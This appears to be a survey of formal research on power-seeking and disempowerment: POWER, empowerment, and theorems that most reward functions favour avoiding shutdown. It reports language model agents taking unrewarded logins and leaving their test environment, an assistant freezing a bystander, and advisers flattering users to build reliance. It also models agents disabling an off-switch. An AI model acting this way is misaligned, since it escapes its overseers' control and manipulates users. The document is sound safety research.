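Everitt and colleagues point out that the value of control and the instrumental control incentive are both defined by hypothetical changes to the environment, and that there is no general reason to expect other policies to stay the same under such changes. Treating all the decisions as one doesn't help, because this works only when a single agent makes them all.

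The tests can also miss an incentive, as they can with Q-learning. Many reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which scores them. If the diagram treats the score as the actor's utility, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. Yet it behaves as if it had one. The critic keeps adjusting its scores to match the rewards, so the actor learns to choose actions that steer the world towards high reward.

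Everitt and colleagues suggest using the single-decision test only when no other mechanism adapts to the change in question. This condition may hold for a thermostat, but it usually won't for an agent that negotiates with people.

### Competition between agents with unrelated goals

An agent's options also affect what others can achieve. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) measures this by extending POWER to two agents. POWER averages the optimal value of a state over many possible reward functions. Agent H stands for a human, and agent A stands for a powerful AI that learns much faster.

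They first train H on many reward functions while A moves at random. They then freeze each of H's policies and train A to do as well as possible against it, again on many reward functions. H's POWER in state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \gamma, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where the average is over pairs of reward functions, one for each agent. A's POWER has the same form with the roles exchanged. The two measures are not symmetrical, because A's policy is the best response to H's, while H's policy was best only when A moved at random.

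The main experiment used a maze with 31 cells. Each state is a pair of positions, one for each agent, which gives 961 states. The agents' goals were unrelated, since every reward was an independent random number between 0 and 1. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the states. A negative correlation means that states useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other.

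| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, a result the researchers call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". With a short horizon and shared cells, for example, H's POWER in one position was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A had more places to go. The conflict was mostly one-sided, because H's position made little difference to A.

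Stopping the agents from sharing a cell reduced conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both had less POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative. With far-sighted agents, A could now trap H in a dead end, and A's POWER was highest in exactly the states where it was positioned to do so. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

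The agents compete even though they can pass through each other, because each agent's reward depends on both positions. Whenever A moves, H faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and they could share cells, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be exactly zero. "Unrelated goals" here therefore means goals that are statistically independent but concern the same things. This reasonably describes two companies that want different uses for the same land, but not two people with separate hobbies.

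Agents with identical goals have identical POWER in every state, so they don't compete. In a smaller experiment on a three-by-three grid, the correlation in POWER stayed negative until the correlation between goals reached about 0.2. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as examples rather than a systematic study, and say that the results depend fairly strongly on how A behaves while H is learning. H never adapts to the trained A, which probably makes H look weaker than a person who could learn from being blocked.

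### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant can take control away from people without competing with them for anything. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied assistants that help one user while a bystander pursues goals of their own nearby. They measured the bystander's control by a version of empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's next few actions determine what happens. An assistant disempowers the bystander if

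$$D_B = J_B^E(\pi_A^{\text{ref}}) - J_B^E(\pi_A) > 0,$$

where $J_B^E$ is the bystander's discounted total empowerment, $\pi_A$ is the trained assistant's policy and $\pi_A^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, in this case acting at random.

The experiments used a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked to goals that moved each time they reached them. Yang and colleagues trained each assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. Neither objective mentioned the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts for each level of ability.

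| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The effect of the freezing action depended on the assistant's objective. With goal inference, the assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user, and the rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent. With empowerment, the rate hardly changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

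Greater ability sometimes reduced harm. Among the empowerment assistants, the rate of harm fell from 56 to 31 per cent when they could move any box, perhaps because they had more ways to help the user without getting in the way. Some of the less able assistants, which could push boxes but not pull them, ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

In other layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander. The bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The measured rates therefore depend on using a random policy as the reference.

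Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the user's reward. The bystander in these experiments plans its routes by a fixed method, so the results don't show what happens when people learn to avoid or resist the assistant.

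### Gaining control through advice

An AI system's control can also grow even if its action space stays the same, because people start to respond differently to its actions. Some researchers have proposed making AI safe by restricting it to answering questions, since people can always ignore the answers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models what happens when people come to rely on those answers.

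In the model, a person follows the adviser's directions a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes after each message $m_t$:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades and $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message builds it. The adviser's reward is approval. It can simply answer, or it can send a flattering and slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The flattering message lowers immediate approval by $c$, but approval also rises with reliance, at a rate $\alpha$.

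Oberman proves that building reliance pays only if the adviser's discount rate exceeds

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\eta = 0.01$ and no fading, the threshold is about 0.91. The first flattering message reduces the adviser's reward by 0.1 and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted total of those additions is 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser's best policy therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones. If the relationship never ends, the adviser sends 64 flattering messages in a row, until the person follows its directions 47 per cent of the time, and then just answers.

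Oberman measures the person's power by what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says. In the example, the person values a hard task at 1 and an easy alternative at 0, and would always choose the hard task without the adviser. Once they follow the adviser's directions 47 per cent of the time, they can guarantee only 0.53 per round, even if the adviser recommends the hard task every time. In that case the person loses nothing in practice, but they could not prevent a loss if the advice changed.

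The model casts doubt on checking an adviser once, before release. A test might confirm that the person hardly relies on the adviser and that no single message can change much, but reliance can grow afterwards while every message still passes the test. Two other safeguards work better, though only in part:

- A permanent cap on reliance limits how much the person's guarantee can fall. Oberman's general bound on the loss is $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ for a cap of $\bar\varepsilon$, when the most there is to lose is $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the bound is therefore informative only for caps below 5 per cent.
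- Resetting the relationship often enough, for example by wiping the adviser's memory, removes the incentive to build reliance. It doesn't help if people trust the adviser heavily from the start of each session.

Neither safeguard reverses harm already done. If an adviser keeps recommending an irreversible mistake, a person who follows only 5 per cent of its advice has a 92 per cent chance of making the mistake within 50 rounds.

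These results come from a model, not from measurements of real users. The model assumes that reliance increases approval, and that people either obey the advice or ignore it, rather than using it to form their own plan. It also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise. Perhaps most importantly, reliance follows a fixed rule, so the person can't notice the flattery and decide to trust the adviser less, as the partner in the trust game would.

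## Measuring how much of the future an agent can control

In the maze experiments, Harris and simonsdsuo measured control with POWER, while Yang and colleagues used empowerment to study assistants. POWER averages over many possible goals, whereas empowerment leaves goals out. The measures often, but not always, agree on which of two situations gives an agent more control, and both depend on the modeller's choices.

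### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a reward function $R$ represents a goal, and the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is how well an agent could achieve that goal from state $s$. The POWER of the state is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

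The expectation averages over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The agent follows the best policy for each reward function, so a state has high POWER if it is a good starting point for many goals, even if no single policy works well for all of them.

The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent is already there and its actions can't affect that reward. The later steps have a total weight of $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Dividing by this total turns the sum into a weighted average reward per step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

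Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a dead end the agent has only one future, whose average reward is 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, it chooses whichever is better. The chance that $n$ such random numbers all fall below $x$ is $x^n$, so the largest of them averages

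$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With two states to choose from, POWER is therefore 2/3.

If the second state always sends the agent straight back, POWER lies between these values. An agent that prefers the second state can be there only on every other step. The average reward is then 2/3 on odd steps and 1/2 on even steps, which gives

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma + \tfrac{2}{3}\gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

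This is close to 2/3 for a very short-sighted agent and falls to 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Controlling more variables

Suppose an agent sets $k$ binary variables once, all at the same time, and they keep those values forever. It can reach $2^k$ final states and picks the best, so

$$\text{POWER} = \frac{2^k}{2^k + 1}.$$

This follows from a more general result in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). POWER is 2/3 with one variable, 4/5 with two and 8/9 with three. The first variable adds 0.167, the second 0.133, the third 0.089 and the tenth only 0.001. A new option helps only if it is better than everything the agent could already reach, which becomes less likely as the agent gains options. Buttons that have no effect don't increase POWER, and neither do duplicates like the second button on the dam's control panel.

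An agent also has less POWER if it has to wait for control. If it can set three variables only after two steps in which it has no choice, its POWER is

$$(1-\gamma^2)\,\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma^2\,\tfrac{8}{9},$$

which is 0.815 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.597 when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that it would be odd to say someone has the power to win the lottery just because some policy buys the winning ticket. They describe an environment where an agent first goes left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, there are three final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniformly distributed rewards, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Yet an agent that learns by trial and error would almost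 certainly never find the two special actions, so in practice it can reach only one final state by going right.

One version of the measure uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. For a far-sighted agent at the start of this environment, this measure is 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 if it learns to reach all five. The agent gains control by learning, although its action space stays the same.

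### Whose goals?

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues note that if the agent is rewarded only for being in a dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

The distribution also determines how POWER grows with the number of variables the agent can set. Suppose there are ten binary variables. The agent can set $k$ of them, and the rest stay at a default value. The table compares three ways of assigning rewards to the final states.

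| Variables the agent sets | Independent reward for each final state | Separate reward for each variable, averaged | Reward of 1 for a single random target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.517 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.550 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.667 | 1.000 |

If each variable has its own reward, the agent earns 2/3 on average instead of 1/2 from each variable it controls, so each one adds the same amount. When there is a single target, as in a lock with ten switches, each extra variable the agent controls doubles POWER, and the last one raises it from 0.5 to 1. Diminishing returns therefore come from independent rewards and are not a general feature of control.

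Small disagreements about the distribution matter less. Turner proves that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 5 per cent of the probability from some reward functions to others changes a state's POWER by at most 0.05. That could still change the result of a close comparison, since under independent rewards the fifth variable adds only about 0.03 to POWER. Theorems about which actions most reward functions favour don't depend on a single distribution.

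### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control that needs no goals. It treats the agent's action as a message and the later state as what arrives at the other end of a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

The mutual information $I$ is the average number of bits that seeing the later state $S'$ reveals about the action $A$. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions, so empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it usually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in their introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment*, that the actions must be interventions, which rules out confounders.

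In a deterministic environment, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that sets $k$ binary variables therefore has $k$ bits of empowerment. Duplicate actions add nothing because they lead to the same state. An agent in a dead end has zero empowerment, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death.

The original definition of empowerment includes only effects that the agent's own sensors detect. An agent that sets three variables but can see only one has one bit of empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), which extends the measure to groups, also uses a sensor to select the parts of the state that an agent seeks to control.

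Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows when it acts. In the cipher example, an agent that writes the encrypted message without knowing the key has no control over what the recipient reads, so its empowerment is zero. Its empowerment is one bit if it knows the key, and about 0.53 bits if a sensor reads the key correctly 90 per cent of the time. With independent random rewards for the two possible readings, the agent with the sensor would have a POWER of 0.633, compared with 0.667 for perfect control and 0.5 for none. The sensor's errors remove almost half of the agent's empowerment but only a fifth of the POWER it would gain from perfect control.

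In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a better causal model. The cipher fits the first claim, because an agent that learns the key gains control without any new actions. The second is less certain, because a person can gain a lot of control by following instructions they don't understand.

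### Where the two measures disagree

Empowerment requires a choice of how many steps to look ahead, and the result can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose an agent in a corridor can enter either of two rooms but must return to the corridor after each visit. Its empowerment is one bit for an odd number of steps, since it could end up in either room, and zero for an even number, since it can only be in the corridor. Turner and colleagues describe a case like this, where empowerment never converges as the horizon grows. POWER does converge because it discounts later steps smoothly, and in the corridor it approaches 7/12.

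Empowerment can miss control over the route to an outcome. Suppose an agent chooses between two states for the first time step, then spends the rest of time in one of two others. In one environment, the first choice also determines the final state, while in another the agent can choose the two separately. In both, the agent can reach either of two states at each time step, so its empowerment is one bit. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and each state's reward drawn independently and uniformly from $[0, 1]$, POWER is 0.617 in the first environment and 0.667 in the second, where the agent can choose the better state at each stage.

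Counting whole trajectories instead of single states fixes this. The first environment then has two trajectories, or one bit, and the second has four, or two bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) use a measure of this kind in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* and show that it can still be a poor guide to whether people can get what they want.

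In one example, a person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can make either of two interfaces work. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible trajectories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing, so there are only 13 trajectories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, and the person would be unable to reach any of the goals.

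POWER with independent uniform rewards would give the same wrong answer. If only the final position counts, the board allows 64 arrangements and has a POWER of 64/65, while the useful interface allows 5 outcomes and has a POWER of 5/6. But POWER gives the right answer if $\mathcal{D}$ contains only the four goals the person might have. Empowerment does too if the sensor registers only those goals, in which case the board gives zero bits of empowerment. Both corrections require someone to specify what matters to the person, which the simple versions of both measures were meant to avoid.

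Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider a measure based on attainment, the probability that the person would achieve each goal if they pursued it. They prove that reliable attainment requires some empowerment. For example, a person who can always achieve any of four separate goals must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. Empowerment does not guarantee reliable attainment, however, as the board example shows.

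They then compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. The average rank correlation between empowerment and a score based on attainment was 0.58, where 1 means that both measures rank the states in the same order. Every outcome in these environments was one of the possible goals, so the environments had nothing like the useless switches to make the measures disagree. In a real system, the agreement could be much weaker.

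Both measures also take a lot of computation. Researchers can estimate POWER by sampling reward functions. A bound in Turner's thesis implies that about 18,400 samples give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the environment, but each sample requires finding an optimal policy. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that the number of action sequences to consider when calculating empowerment grows exponentially with the horizon. With five actions, there are nearly 10 million sequences of ten steps.

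### Would an agent seek empowerment for its own sake?

In most arguments about power-seeking, an agent seeks control as a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an agent could also come to seek control by reducing its uncertainty. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and every sequence of actions, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own behaviour.

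Their argument relies on variational empowerment, an approximation to empowerment. In simplified form,

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{var}} = \mathfrak{E} - K,$$

where $K$ measures how far the agent's predictions of its own actions are from the optimal policy, and is never negative. As Self-AIXI learns, $K$ shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent maximises variational empowerment and that power-seeking can follow directly from this.

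The conclusion seems too strong. Reducing $K$ closes the gap between the approximation and the agent's true empowerment, but it doesn't move the agent to a state where true empowerment is higher. An agent in a dead end could learn to predict itself perfectly and still control nothing. Hayashi and Takahashi add that maximising reward often requires reaching states with more control, but that is the familiar instrumental argument for seeking power. They report no experiments.

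Curiosity and empowerment can also lead an agent to behave differently. Yiu and colleagues explain that an agent that seeks new information can get stuck watching television static, which is always surprising but beyond its influence. Salge and colleagues note that an agent that maximises empowerment will settle for a state that gives it a lot of control, even if it knows little about the rest of its environment. Designers can make an agent seek control for its own sake by adding empowerment to its reward, as some do to encourage exploration, but it is much less clear that the same drive would emerge from learning alone.

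### Measuring empowerment in language model agents

A language model that browses the web has too many possible actions and observations for anyone to calculate its empowerment exactly. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates a related quantity, effective empowerment, from records of what agents did. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's actual choices carry about later states, without maximizing over all the ways it could have acted.

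The method converts text into lists of numbers, placing different descriptions of the same situation close together. It then trains neural networks to score how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much information the action carries about the later observation. In two text-based games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

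Agents with higher effective empowerment usually earned more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in one game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the other. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, effective empowerment rose with reward in three of four areas, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no clear relationship in the fourth area, online shopping, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

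Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure detects an agent gaining access to more of its environment. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in, and they gave no reward for doing so. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 (the approximation can produce negative values). Most of the difference came from the password, since a username alone gives no access. A monitor could use a jump in the score as a warning without a list of every kind of access that might be dangerous.

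High scores can also be misleading. On a simulated copy of Reddit, an agent using the model Qwen2.5 left the test environment for real external websites in 40 per cent of its runs. It failed its tasks but had high effective empowerment because it reached many different pages. This result might be useful for safety monitoring, since the agent had gone beyond its intended limits. In a customer service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher because they invented invalid commands that produced varied error messages.

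An agent with low effective empowerment may still be able to control a lot. If it always takes the same action in a given state, its effective empowerment there is zero, because its choice carries no information, even if it could have done many other things. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that agents pursuing a goal rationally tend to become predictable in this way. An agent that had obtained an administrator's password but not yet used it could therefore have high empowerment and very low effective empowerment.

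## Why most reward functions favour keeping more options

A state with high POWER is a good starting point for many goals on average. But an agent has only one reward function, and its best course may be to head for a state with few options. Turner and colleagues used a counting argument to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for at least half of reward functions, in a sense explained below. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also used counting to show that this share gets closer to one as the number of extra options grows.

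### Counting permutations

Turner and Tadepalli consider a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the rewards for these endings are 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
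| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases. These six reward functions make up an orbit, the set of all reward functions produced by permuting one function's rewards among the states. The count is the same for any three different rewards, because the highest is assigned to death in a third of the permutations.

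With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 there are only three permutations. Survival is strictly better in one of them and ties with death in the other two. To deal with ties, Turner and colleagues count only strict preferences. Most reward functions favour option $B$ over option $A$ if, for every reward function $R$,

$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : B \text{ is better}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : A \text{ is better}\}.$$

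The inequality must hold in every orbit separately, so a designer can't avoid the result by choosing an unusual kind of reward function. At least half of that function's permutations that aren't indifferent will still favour $B$.

### Fitting one set of futures inside another

In the Pac-Man example, each option leads straight to a fixed ending. More generally, an action makes a set of futures possible, where each future is a list of the discounted visits to each state under some policy.

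In a simplified version of the environment in Turner and colleagues' paper, an agent goes left or right from a starting state and can't come back. On the left it arrives at state $L$, where it can stay forever or step to a neighbouring state $L'$ that sends it straight back. On the right it arrives at $R$, which has a neighbour $R'$, and here the agent can stay in either state or alternate between them. Swapping the names $L$ and $R$, and the names $L'$ and $R'$, turns the two futures on the left, staying and alternating, into two of the three futures on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side, plus the option of staying in $R'$.

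Let $V_{\text{left}}(r)$ and $V_{\text{right}}(r)$ be the most that the agent can earn on each side with rewards $r$, and let $\phi r$ be the same rewards after the swap. If going left is strictly better with rewards $r$, then

$$V_{\text{right}}(\phi r) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(r) \;>\; V_{\text{right}}(r) \;\ge\; V_{\text{left}}(\phi r).$$

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, the copy on the right is worth what the left side was worth before. The second is the assumption. The third holds because, with the original rewards, the copy on the right is worth what the left side is worth after the swap. So going right is strictly better with rewards $\phi r$. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours right, and no two have the same partner, because repeating the swap restores the original.

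Suppose two of the five states have a reward of 1 and the other three have 0. The orbit then contains ten reward functions, few enough to count in full.

| What the agent maximises | Favour left | Tie | Favour right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the next state only | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Discounted total, for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Long-run average reward | 3 | 2 | 5 |

An agent that cares only about the next state has no reason to prefer going right, because each action leads to exactly one next state. An agent that looks further ahead has a reason when the rewards are at $L'$ and $R'$, because it can stay in $R'$ but has to keep leaving $L'$. The swap leaves this reward function unchanged, so there is no matching reward function that favours left to offset it.

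Turner and colleagues prove that in a fork like this one, going right also leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions. They suggest that similar reasoning applies to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase immediately would strictly reduce the robot's options, so optimal policies should tend to avoid doing so.

### Final states and shutdown

An exact copy is hard to find in most environments. If an extra corridor made the agent reach $R$ one step later than $L$, the discounted visits on the two sides would no longer match. Turner and colleagues get a result that applies more widely by assuming that the agent maximises its average reward over an infinite future, so that delays don't matter.

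What matters then is the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\, (1-\gamma)\, \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

An agent that ends up alternating between two states spends half its time in each, while one that settles in a single state spends all its time there. That single state counts as a final state for this purpose.

The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns, $D$ and $D'$. Most reward functions favour ending up in $D$ if two conditions hold. First, swapping some states places a copy of $D'$ inside $D$. Second, any pattern outside both sets that could be uniquely best for some reward function shares no states with the patterns in $D$ or $D'$.

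With final states the copying is easy, because any one of them is a copy of any other. Suppose an agent can go left to one final state or right to a choice of $n$. Take any reward function that makes the left state strictly best, and swap its reward with that of one of the states on the right. Going right is now strictly better. There are $n$ such swaps, and they always produce different reward functions, because the position of the highest reward identifies which swap someone made. Each reward function that favours left therefore has $n$ counterparts that favour right. In every orbit, going right is at least as good for a share of at least

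$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

If no two final states have equal rewards, the share is exactly this, because a random permutation is equally likely to put the highest reward on any of the $n+1$ states.

The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least half of reward functions favour keeping more options. Turner and colleagues asked whether more symmetries would strengthen this guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do. In the 2021 paper's main example, where the agent can end up in a dead end or in one of three other final states, the guaranteed share rises from a half to three-quarters. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the full game of Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die immediately.

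Shutdown fits this pattern if the agent can do nothing afterwards. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and set $k$ binary variables, which then keep their values forever. Staying on leads to $2^k$ final states and shutting down leads to one, so the share of reward functions that favour staying on is at least $2^k/(2^k+1)$.

| Variables the agent can set | Final states if it stays on | Smallest share of an orbit for which staying on is optimal |
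|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |

Each extra variable roughly halves the share of reward functions for which shutdown can be strictly best.

The formula is the same as the one for the POWER of an agent that sets $k$ variables. With independent uniform rewards, the average value of the best of $n$ states equals the probability that this best state has a higher reward than one further state, which here is shutdown.

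The theorem covers where an agent ends up, not every state it passes through. A robot that could stop forever at a particular spot in a room will tend not to stop there, but it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent whose best final state is somewhere else must avoid shutdown entirely.

Maximising average reward also makes an agent willing to accept any one-off loss of reward for a lasting gain. Suppose disabling the off-switch reduces reward by 0.5 once and then adds 0.01 at every later step. An agent that maximises average reward disables it, because a single loss doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. With discounting, the agent disables it only if $0.01\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds 0.5, which requires the discount factor $\gamma$ to be above about 0.98.

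In the shutdown example, the theorem extends to a series of choices, although a forum post, *From single choice to successive choices*, treats it as a result about a single choice. Suppose the agent sets its ten variables one at a time and can shut down before each one. When one variable is left, staying on leads to only two final states, so a count starting from that point guarantees only that two-thirds of reward functions favour staying on. But the agent got there by following its own reward function. If its favourite of the 1,025 final states is some setting of the variables, it has no reason to shut down at any stage, so the share of reward functions that favour staying on remains 1,024/1,025 for the whole sequence.

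### Discounting and detours

Real agents usually discount later rewards, and then the path matters as well as the destination. Suppose that going left leads straight to one final state, while going right leads to a corridor for one step and then to a choice of $n$ final states. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that the left state's reward is below any value $v$ is $v$ itself. The chance that going right is better is therefore the average reward per step on the right, after discounting:

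$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With 1,024 final states on the right, this is 0.994 at $\gamma = 0.99$, 0.949 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 0.75 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is 0.5, however many final states lie beyond the corridor.

With other rewards, the short-sighted agent can even prefer the side with fewer options. Suppose there are two final states on the right, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the rewards for the left state, the corridor and the two right-hand states are 10, 9, 6 and −100 in some order. Going left is better in 14 of the 24 arrangements, partly because an agent going right can't avoid the −100 when it is in the corridor. For an agent that maximises average reward, the corridor's reward doesn't matter, and going left is best in only 8 of the 24.

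Turner made a similar correction in *2019 Review Rewrite*, a revision of an earlier post on power-seeking. When very low rewards are rarer but more extreme than high ones, mixing several rewards makes a very high total less likely, so the path with more options can be less likely to be optimal. Turner concluded that the link between having more power and being optimal "just isn't true in general", and replaced the general claim with conditions under which the link holds.

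Seeking power is not always optimal, even for a very far-sighted agent. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers arise if an agent can either go straight to a junction with two final states beyond it or first enter a waiting room, where it can stay forever or continue to the junction. The waiting room has more POWER because it gives access to three final states instead of two. But entering it is optimal only if staying there has the highest reward of the three. Otherwise, the detour delays the agent's arrival at the best final state.

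This happens because the agent has a single goal. POWER measures how useful a state would be to someone who didn't yet know their reward function, but the agent in the theorem already knows its own. It keeps options open when they include the future its reward function ranks highest, and it gives up all the others as soon as keeping them would interfere with reaching that future.

### From permutations to probabilities

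The share of 1,024/1,025 is a proportion of permutations, not a probability. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Suppose a designer wants a machine to switch itself off after a test and gives the highest reward to shutdown. Staying on is optimal for almost every permutation of that reward function, but the designer won't pick one at random.

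The theorems also cover uncertainty about the reward function. One can represent the uncertainty as a probability distribution, permute the states in the same way as before, and compare the resulting distributions. For most of them, the larger set of options is at least as likely to contain the optimal one. If the original distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform rewards do, permuting the states leaves it unchanged, so the result holds for that distribution itself. But if someone believes with 90 per cent confidence that a system's reward function favours shutdown, the permuted distributions describe beliefs about different systems, so the theorems give that person no reason to become less confident.

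In the abstract of the 2022 thesis, Turner suggests that because most agent goals conflict with ours, an agent "would very probably resist correction". Moving from a count of goals to a probability requires a further assumption about which goals agents are likely to have. The assumption may be reasonable in some cases. Being switched off is the best outcome for few useful tasks, so the true probability could be higher than the count, though it could also be lower. But evidence for the assumption has to come from how people specify rewards and what training produces.

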